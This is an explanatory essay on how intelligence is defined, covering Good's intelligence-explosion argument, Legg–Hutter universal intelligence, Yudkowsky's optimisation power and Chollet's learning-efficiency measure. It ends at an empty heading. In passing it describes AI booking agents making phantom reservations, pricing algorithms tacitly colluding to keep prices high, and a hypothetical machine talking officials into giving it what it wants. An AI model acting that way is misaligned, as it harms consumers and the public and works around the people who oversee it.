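# What counts as intelligence, and whether a self-improving optimiser could have it

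## What an intelligence explosion is and why the definition of intelligence matters to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, so that capability rises very fast. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It remained speculation for more than half a century, but Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are now starting to pursue it. AI researchers still disagree about whether it is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

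The disagreement is partly about hardware, money and the difficulty of research, and partly about the word "intelligence". People who discuss an intelligence explosion usually use the word to mean the ability to achieve goals, which a machine might have on its own and without resembling a person. Others hold that general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, depends on other people, on culture or on a human kind of reflection. Many of them conclude that a single machine could not improve itself explosively. The two groups may disagree about what machines can do, or they may only be using the same word for different things.

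### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

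The original takes only a few lines and leaves the reader to fill in several steps. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People build a machine, M1, that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so M1 surpasses every human at designing machines.
3. M1 is itself a machine that humans managed to design. Since M1 can design better machines than any human can, it can design one better than itself, M2.
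4. M2 is a better designer than M1, so it can design M3, and so on.
5. Unless something interrupts the sequence, the machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step comes from *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument. The fourth is only implicit in Good, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Good thought the first step was within reach. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had already sketched a route. Engineers would build a machine with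 the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby, and spend a small percentage more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of the first step but has no bearing on the later steps.

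Good's loop requires only one ability, skill at designing machines. He defines his machine as better than people at everything intellectual, which includes designing machines. The second step therefore follows from the definition, and the difficulty moves to the first step, building the machine.

The use of the word is more doubtful in the fourth step. M1 outdoes humans at every activity by definition, but M2 is only "better" than M1, and the definition does not specify what it is better at. If M2 is a better chemist but no better a designer, the sequence stops. This gap is easy to miss when "better" is read as "more intelligent", since most people assume that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards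 it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The first four steps then hold because every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the fifth fails because no machine gets much more than a fifth above the starting point, however long the series runs.

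Good considered a similar objection in 1962. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, presses the objection much harder, arguing that the whole case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. Someone could fully accept Good's definition of intelligence and still agree with Thorstad.

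Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". Its first premise is that any increase in some capacity, G, brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. The second is that people can build a system with more G than they have, and the third is that another capacity people care about, H, rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If these premises hold, both G and H will explode, barring what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

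Good's version uses "intelligence" both for the ability that drives the loop and for the abilities that people hope for or fear at the end of it. Whether these go together is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from case to case. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. His version also suggests that Good's definition is stricter than an explosion requires. A system well below human level overall could in principle start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors, although Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that any such system is possible.

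### The loop, the superintelligence and the optimiser

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. AI contributes to AI research, and the improved AI contributes more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, so the term covers more than a single program rewriting its own code. The loop can also run through better training data, better chip designs and a division of labour among many AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that includes human researchers as well as AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware.

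Ord uses the term broadly, applying it even where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, meant something narrower, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, as distinct from improvement at some task. The difference matters in practice. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that was asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members soon found that they had to settle what they meant by the term. Conitzer remarks that if it covers a process that AI greatly accelerates while humans still carry out some of the steps, it already seems to describe the present.

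A self-improvement loop is not by itself an intelligence explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that even measured gains in a system's ability to improve AI over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

The loop might produce a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon (2021) quote in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field people care about. Like Good's, this definition is based on performance across domains, and it leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it has experiences. Bostrom's earlier version, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), explicitly includes social skills, along with scientific creativity and general wisdom. It also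 excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

An optimiser is a system that searches for actions or plans that score well on any given goal. A car's navigation system, for example, finds the quickest route to the destination the driver enters, without assessing whether the trip is worth making. Skill at finding effective means to given goals is called instrumental intelligence. The Legg–Hutter measure is one attempt to quantify it, using a formal score of an agent's success across many environments. People who argue about whether a machine could improve itself explosively often have in mind a very capable optimiser working by itself.

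### Three claims about social intelligence, and a skill

The usual reply to that picture is that intelligence is social. That claim can mean several things, which affect Good's argument in different ways.

It may be a *constitutive claim*, that being intelligent consists partly in taking part in social life. Similarly, someone alone on an island may be generous and handy with tools, but cannot be a good neighbour without neighbours. If intelligence works the same way, a machine that takes no part in social life is not intelligent, however good its designs are.

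The *origin claim* is that general intelligence can arise only through social life, whether by evolution or by learning from others. Similarly, a child can learn a first language only from people who already use it, but a castaway can still speak their first language after years alone. On this view, a solitary machine could be intelligent if its intelligence had arisen socially. Good could have accepted this claim without changing his argument, since he expected his machine to be taught much as a child is. He thought it would need a strong command of ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly.

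According to the *collective claim*, what we call human intelligence belongs mostly to groups and cultures, and only partly to single brains. A family doctor who cures an infection with penicillin did not discover the drug, probably could not manufacture it, and relies on trials that strangers ran. If she had the same brain in the fourteenth century, her patient might well die. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) holds that "no mind is an island", and that the explosion is happening in societies of people and AI systems and has already begun. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009) instead credits human brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical advances, and says that every invention and theory had to pass through some human intellect. That last point seems right, but it could be true even if no single intellect contributed more than a tiny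 part of the total.

The collective claim bears on Good's comparison of his machine with "any man however clever", because no one man designs a modern computer. Bostrom mentioned in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that outdid each of those engineers separately might still fall short of what they achieve together, using their tools and the published literature. Good had a possible answer in his 1962 essay, where he expected machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Whether linked machines would do the work of a research community is an open empirical question that a definition of "intelligence" does not settle.

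Social skill, the ability to understand, predict, persuade and cooperate with others, is a separate matter. A solitary optimiser could in principle have it, as an ability directed at people in the way chess skill is directed at positions on a board. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to have it. So although a superintelligence would need to understand people, this does not establish the constitutive, origin or collective claim. Social skill is also separable from community membership in humans, since a confidence trickster may read people superbly without belonging to any community, and a shy mathematician may be a full member of one despite reading people badly.

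### A test for verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once somebody separates the two senses, there is nothing left to argue about.

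His test, the method of elimination, is to bar the word and ask both parties to state their disagreement without it. If they can, the dispute has some substance; otherwise it was probably verbal. He makes an exception for words so basic that a language has no other way to state the issue, as "good" might be in a language with only one moral term. "Intelligence" does not seem to be such a word, since people can speak instead of proving theorems or designing chips. In a dispute about machines, the parties would therefore replace "intelligence" with a description of the ability they mean and see whether they still disagree about what machines can do.

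Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion might say that a machine more intelligent than people will design one more intelligent still, and will soon leave people behind. A sceptic might answer that this is impossible, because intelligence is social and a machine working alone has none. Without the word "intelligent", the believer would have to say something like this instead: a machine that is better than any human team at finding designs for AI systems will also find a design for a machine that is even better at finding them.

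The sceptic may reply that a machine could well do that, but that she would not call it intelligence. The dispute is then verbal, because her constitutive claim was a rule about a word, and the believer can still expect the explosion under another name. Or she may reply that a machine working alone would not keep finding better designs. She may argue that researchers catch their errors largely because other people with different assumptions attack their work, and that a lone machine would go on approving its own mistakes. This is a real disagreement, which they could investigate by running such a machine and counting how many of its improvements survive testing by outsiders. She may also hold both views at once, and Chalmers thinks that many disputes are partly verbal in this way.

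The same test applies to the believer. Suppose he adds that the machine, being so intelligent, will easily talk officials into giving it whatever it wants. Without the word "intelligent", his claim is that a machine very good at designing AI systems will also be very good at persuading officials. That may be true, but he has not yet given any argument that the two abilities go together.

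## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter accepted that no definition is objectively the correct one, but they found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these features define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

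A few of the 71 definitions are harder to reduce to achieving goals. For the psychologist Anne Anastasi, intelligence is the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. For Howard Gardner, it is the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answer Anastasi by counting culture as part of the agent's environment. That keeps most of what she meant, since someone who gets on well in a culture is achieving goals in an environment. It doesn't work as well for Gardner, because in his definition the problems that count also depend on what a culture values. Someone who brilliantly solves problems that nobody values is intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but perhaps not by Gardner's. Legg and Hutter therefore leave out his claim that culture is part of what defines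 intelligence, but they haven't refuted it.

Those who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals had a practical reason for doing so. Many other definitions explain intelligence through understanding, abstract thought or imagination, which are no easier to define, and nobody knows how to look for them in a machine. Yudkowsky complained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions were "black boxes containing human parts".

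### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward conveys the goal without any need for language, much as a trainer uses treats to get a dog to do a trick. The agent's score is then

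Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where:

- π is the agent. Formally it is only a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history. A maze could be an environment, and so could a game of chess against a particular opponent.
- Σ means adding up over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1.
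- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine". The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, whereas a long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself.
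- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple patterns. An agent with the same preference will tend to do well in the environments that are weighted most heavily.

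Some weighting of problems is unavoidable. The "No Free Lunch" theorems are often taken to show that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other, and critics have argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply because their measure gives environments unequal weights. This seems right, but it means the idea of a generally intelligent agent depends on the choice of weights.

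The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even obvious patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score, but they suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses.

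AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every computable environment it might be in, using the weights above as initial probabilities. It updates these probabilities as observations come in and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would take an impossible amount of computing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that approximates the score.

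AIXI is the best agent on average, but not necessarily in each environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins each note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent agent will be saying yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the better bet given what the player knew.

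### A solitary agent and a sociable one

A toy example with three environments shows how the formula treats social skill. Two of them, A and B, are simple puzzles. The third, C, contains other agents whose cooperation is needed to earn anything there.

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Solitary agent's reward | Sociable agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
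| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C (other agents) | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | | 0.338 | 0.301 |

The solitary agent scores higher, although it is only slightly better at two puzzles and is completely helpless among other agents. Perfect social skill adds less than 0.001 to the sociable agent's score. Social skill counts here only as reward in some environments, just as skill at mazes does, and complex environments have very little weight.

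The result depends on the example having only one social environment, C, and on how complex C is. With 39 environments like C, the sociable agent would score higher, so a skill that helps in many complex environments can still matter a good deal. The sociable agent would also score higher with C alone if C's complexity were 4 bits or fewer. Some social environments are simple, such as a repeated game against an opponent who copies the agent's last move, but a human society, with its languages and laws, would presumably need a far longer program.

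*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports a similar problem in practice. Researchers had built a prototype test on these principles, in which the subject moves around a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil also move around it, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them in a fixed pattern. When both people and learning algorithms took the test, people usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the environments rarely contained any other real agents, so the test hardly measured social intelligence. The scores may also have been close because people rely on knowledge built up over years, which such a test gives them little chance to apply.

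Adding other agents to the test is hard because the difficulty of a social environment depends on how intelligent the others are, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposed solution called the Darwin–Wallace distribution. It starts with a population of mostly very simple agents, lets them interact, replaces those that earn little reward, and repeats. Each generation should be a more demanding society than the last. The procedure seems to require far too much computation to run in full, but it shows that a definition based on performance can give social life as much weight as anyone likes. An agent would still be scored on what it achieves, not on whether it belongs.

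### Who chooses the reference machine?

The complexities in the table are relative to a reference machine and might differ on another. Suppose that on a second machine they are 3 bits for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The solitary agent would then score about 0.169 and the sociable one 0.4, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching machines can increase any complexity by at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines were simple. But even a limited change in complexity can change a weight greatly. In the example, C becomes 8 bits simpler, which makes its weight 256 times as large.

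Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a bad choice of weights can make AIXI follow any computable way of behaving, even one as stupid as always pressing the left-hand button. They describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left, but gives it no reward for the rest of time once it does anything else, which they call going to hell. They then choose weights that make this environment count for a great deal, while every other computable environment still counts for something. An AIXI with these weights will press left for as long as that promises even a small reward. Even if the other buttons are safe, it never finds out, because it would have to press one.

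AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different machine's weights, and any computable behaviour, including always pressing left, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable machine's weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would not favour button-pressers, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. One could require a machine that a good machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that one must then choose the good machine. The problem arises only for agents that act. In pure prediction, switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. *A Decision Theoretic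 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

None of this undermines the verbal definition. When one agent is better than another at achieving goals in nearly every environment anyone would think of testing, the choice of machine is unlikely to matter. It matters when each agent is better than the other at something, as in the toy example, and most disputes about social intelligence are of that kind. Someone who thinks social life deserves more weight can choose a machine on which societies are simple, and the formula gives her opponent no grounds for objecting.

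### Computing cost and Yudkowsky's alternative

The formula ignores how much computing an agent uses. Agent and environment take turns, and the length of a turn doesn't affect the score, so a machine that spends a century on every move loses nothing. A huge table listing the best response to every possible history would score as highly as a clever program that gave the same responses. Legg and Hutter accept this. They say that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as an important aim for AI research, but not as part of what intelligence is. The score does reward learning quickly from experience, since an agent that needs many attempts misses rewards along the way. Other definitions make this efficiency in learning central.

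Their view is reasonable for many purposes, but an intelligence explosion has to be fast. If each machine in Good's sequence took a thousand years to design its successor, the sequence might go on forever without being an explosion.

Yudkowsky's definition takes into account the resources an agent uses. It starts from the agent's optimisation power, which *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines as follows. One ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent brought about, and counts how many times the whole space of outcomes must be halved to get down to that fraction. That count is the optimisation power in bits. Achieving the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes is worth 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Achieving the fourth best is worth 8, because four outcomes are at least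 that good and halving 1,024 eight times leaves four.

Optimisation power alone is not intelligence. A thief who tries 1,024 keys in a lock until one opens it has also achieved 10 bits, but he needn't be clever to do it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly objected that the measure left out the number of trials. Another asked how it differed from wealth and power, which also help people bring about unlikely things. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", addresses both objections. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to AI risk, explains efficiency as optimisation power divided by the resources used. The thief's many attempts therefore lower his score, as does the money a billionaire uses. By this measure, natural selection, which produced the eye, is a powerful optimiser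 but a very unintelligent one, because it needed an enormous number of births and deaths. The cross-domain requirement excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

This is closer to what the argument about self-improvement needs, but it is much less exact. MIRI calls it an imprecise working definition. Nobody has said how to combine electricity, money and time into a single measure of resources, and the ranking of two agents may depend on the method used. The number of bits also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, represents this with a default distribution over outcomes, which can describe what to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A gardener whose roses flower in June has achieved much more if the default is a random arrangement of molecules than if it is the roses left alone. Somebody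 has to choose the default before measuring anything, much as with Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

Both definitions leave the choice of goal open. This is partly why people who use these definitions find it natural to think that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

### All computable tasks, or the ones people care about?

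Most computable environments interest no one. MIRI suggests giving more weight to the goals and environments that matter to people, who care more about whether a machine can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can do in the solar system than inside a black hole. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, also allows for restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". AIXI would lose many of its optimality guarantees under a strict restriction, so the report suggests one could instead make such tasks more probable without excluding the others.

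Either change would probably give social skill much more weight, since so much of what people want done involves other people. It would also restore some of what Legg and Hutter left out of Gardner's definition, because what counts as intelligent would depend partly on human interests. A solitary machine could still score highly if it was good at dealing with people when it had to.

Good's loop depends on skill at designing AI systems, but neither the original weights nor the human-centred ones make that skill dominate the score. A machine could therefore move far up the Legg–Hutter scale by getting better at thousands of other things while remaining a mediocre designer of AI. A machine that excelled at AI research and nothing else, as Deep Blue did at chess, would have a very low score, even if it could start the loop. The definition makes "more intelligent" precise, at least once someone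 has chosen the reference machine, but it does not support Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

### Optimisers among agents who adapt

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals encourages a mistake about other agents. Citing Legg and Hutter among others, they attribute three assumptions to mainstream AI research: that the environment does not depend on how the system behaves, that it will be the same after release as it was in training, and that other agents are just part of it, to be predicted like the weather. They call an extremely capable system built on these assumptions a solipsistic superintelligence.

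Trivedi and colleagues use hiring as one example of why the assumptions fail. A company's screening program might learn that good employees tend to have mentioned volunteering in their applications, and begin to favour applicants who do. Once applicants hear about this, they mention volunteering whether or not they have done any, and soon mentioning it no longer helps predict who will be a good employee. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining. They expect the problem to get worse as systems become more capable, because the more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason other people have to adapt.

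Trivedi and colleagues argue that intelligence alone would not let a machine predict how people will adapt. No system like it has ever been released, so it would have no data on what happens when one is. People would also react to its predictions, and their reactions could combine in too many ways to work through. They add that even if the machine could predict everything, people in an open society expect to be able to challenge the decisions that affect them, and an accurate forecast of their behaviour does not let them do that.

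The first three difficulties are real, but generals and chief executives face them too, and some still do much better than others. The difficulties show that no agent could predict a society perfectly, but a machine might still predict one better than any human could. The point about legitimacy, by contrast, gives people a reason to object to a machine that runs their affairs without consulting them, but such a machine might still be very good at achieving its goals.

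*From AGI to ASI* replies briefly to Trivedi and colleagues that the set of all computable tasks includes changing environments and every computable cooperative task, so in principle an agent that came close to the maximum score would not be solipsistic. The paper concedes in a footnote that, in practice, building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take careful training and evaluation, well beyond the current practice of scoring systems on many mostly static tasks. Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is an author of both papers.

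The reply is largely correct about the definition. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so the formula covers applicants who learn from the screening program's past decisions. It does not cover people who respond to the program's rules before it has acted on them, for instance by reading its code, because the formula's environments respond only to actions. AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *From AGI to ASI* credits Meulemans and colleagues (2025) with an extension of the theory that allows for such worlds.

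However, an environment can be included in the sum and still count for little. In the toy example, the solitary agent won despite earning zero reward in the only environment that contained anyone else. The remark is about agents near the maximum, and an agent far below it can still be better than people at many things.

The two papers also mean different things by cooperation. For Trivedi and colleagues, it is the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. They imagine three competing AI reservation services in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, which leaves empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat, even though each service carried out its own objective flawlessly. They note that real pricing algorithms have learned to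 keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another, which increases the sellers' rewards. A Legg–Hutter score measures one agent's reward, so an agent that did this in every market would score well. High scores on tasks that reward cooperation show that an agent can cooperate, but not whether it will when cheating earns a higher reward.

Trivedi and colleagues do not deny that a solipsistic machine could be an extremely capable problem solver, and they expect such methods to keep working in narrow domains. Much of AI research may be such a domain, because a faster way to multiply matrices still works after a machine has found it, and chips do not adapt to counter their designers. Their argument is stronger for the parts of the self-improvement loop that depend on other people, such as raising money, buying chips and getting permission to build power stations.

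## Intelligence measured against human abilities and human learning

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on what people are good at. Other definitions measure machines against people, some by comparing their abilities with an educated adult's and another by comparing how efficiently they learn. None of these definitions requires a machine to live among people, although some give it credit for understanding people.

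### Ability profiles and levels

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, has its own account of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists group the tests by how their scores correlate. The result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes as three layers: a general factor called g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The 16 broad abilities include smell and touch, but none is specifically social. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to this work.

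*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the model into a test for machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test gives equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Two OpenAI models that are now well out of date, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation.

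Social skill makes up only a small part of the test and has no category of its own. Recognising emotions in faces comes under vision, for example, and some empathy comes under common sense. The clearest item is theory of mind, the understanding that other people's beliefs may differ from one's own, which is worth 2%. In one sample question, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps inside, and the machine must say whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know about them. A machine that failed every such question could still score 98%. It would not count as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that term for a score of 100%. The test also covers history, current affairs and popular culture, so a machine must know a good deal about human society to pass, though it doesn't have to belong to one.

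In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which also compare AI with humans. They rate a system on how well it performs and on whether its abilities are narrow or general. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (better than every human). Level 4 requires a system to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow examples. A general system must also be able to learn new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, so they do not require consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality is a matter of degree, and proposed five levels of generality as well.

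Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, whether for social, economic or artistic reasons. Many such tasks, like teaching and selling, depend on dealing with people, so a system would probably need social skill to count as general, but only as one competence among many.

Neither yardstick is designed to track the abilities that would drive an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and say that "recursive AI" could arrive before or after AGI. They define it as AI that can do all of AI research and development by itself and so create markedly better systems. A deaf machine could not score above 90% on their test, but deafness would not hinder it much in writing code. A lack of long-term memory would hinder it much more, because research projects last for weeks or months. Morris and colleagues would classify a machine as superhuman but narrow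 if it outdid everyone at AI research and could do nothing else.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychometric definition also does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A machine might pass every test people set and never start its own research project. That would matter less if people or other programs prompted it.

### Chollet's definition

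An ability profile records what a system can do but not how it gained those abilities. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that intelligence lies in how a system acquires its abilities. When a person plays chess well, we infer that they are intelligent, because they must have learned the game with a general ability that would also let them learn other things. The inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers built in much of its skill. Chollet credits the engineers with the intelligence and considers such a program to have none.

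Practice can hide a lack of intelligence in the same way. With unlimited practice, a program could master any video game just by storing every situation it has seen and copying the response from the most similar one. OpenAI Five, a program that played a restricted version of the game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet concludes that developers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying data.

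He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, its score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where:

- Skill is how well the system performs after learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution remains to be worked out, given what the system started with and the simplest solution that would have worked in training. It is zero if repeating that solution is enough.
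- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it started.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it received while learning, as a proportion of the information in the solution.

The last three rely on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Chollet then averages the scores over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value more.

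Suppose that machines A and B learn the same unfamiliar game and both reach a skill of 0.8. Both started with priors of 0.1, and generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. A needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. B needed 0.7, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A is therefore twice as intelligent for this game, although someone who watched them play afterwards could not tell them apart. A would also have scored higher if they had needed equal experience but B had started with more built-in knowledge.

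Legg and Hutter's measure gives the maximum score to a huge table of best responses, but Chollet's definition would give it zero because the table has nothing left to learn.

He also rejects their attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, like the human body. A fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore measures intelligence over tasks that matter to people. He allows that machines might learn more efficiently than people or learn a wider range of things, so his definition doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, although he had argued in a 2017 essay that there would not be one because intelligence depends on its surroundings.

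In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense is just efficient learning. Chollet might not disagree, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

### The ARC tests

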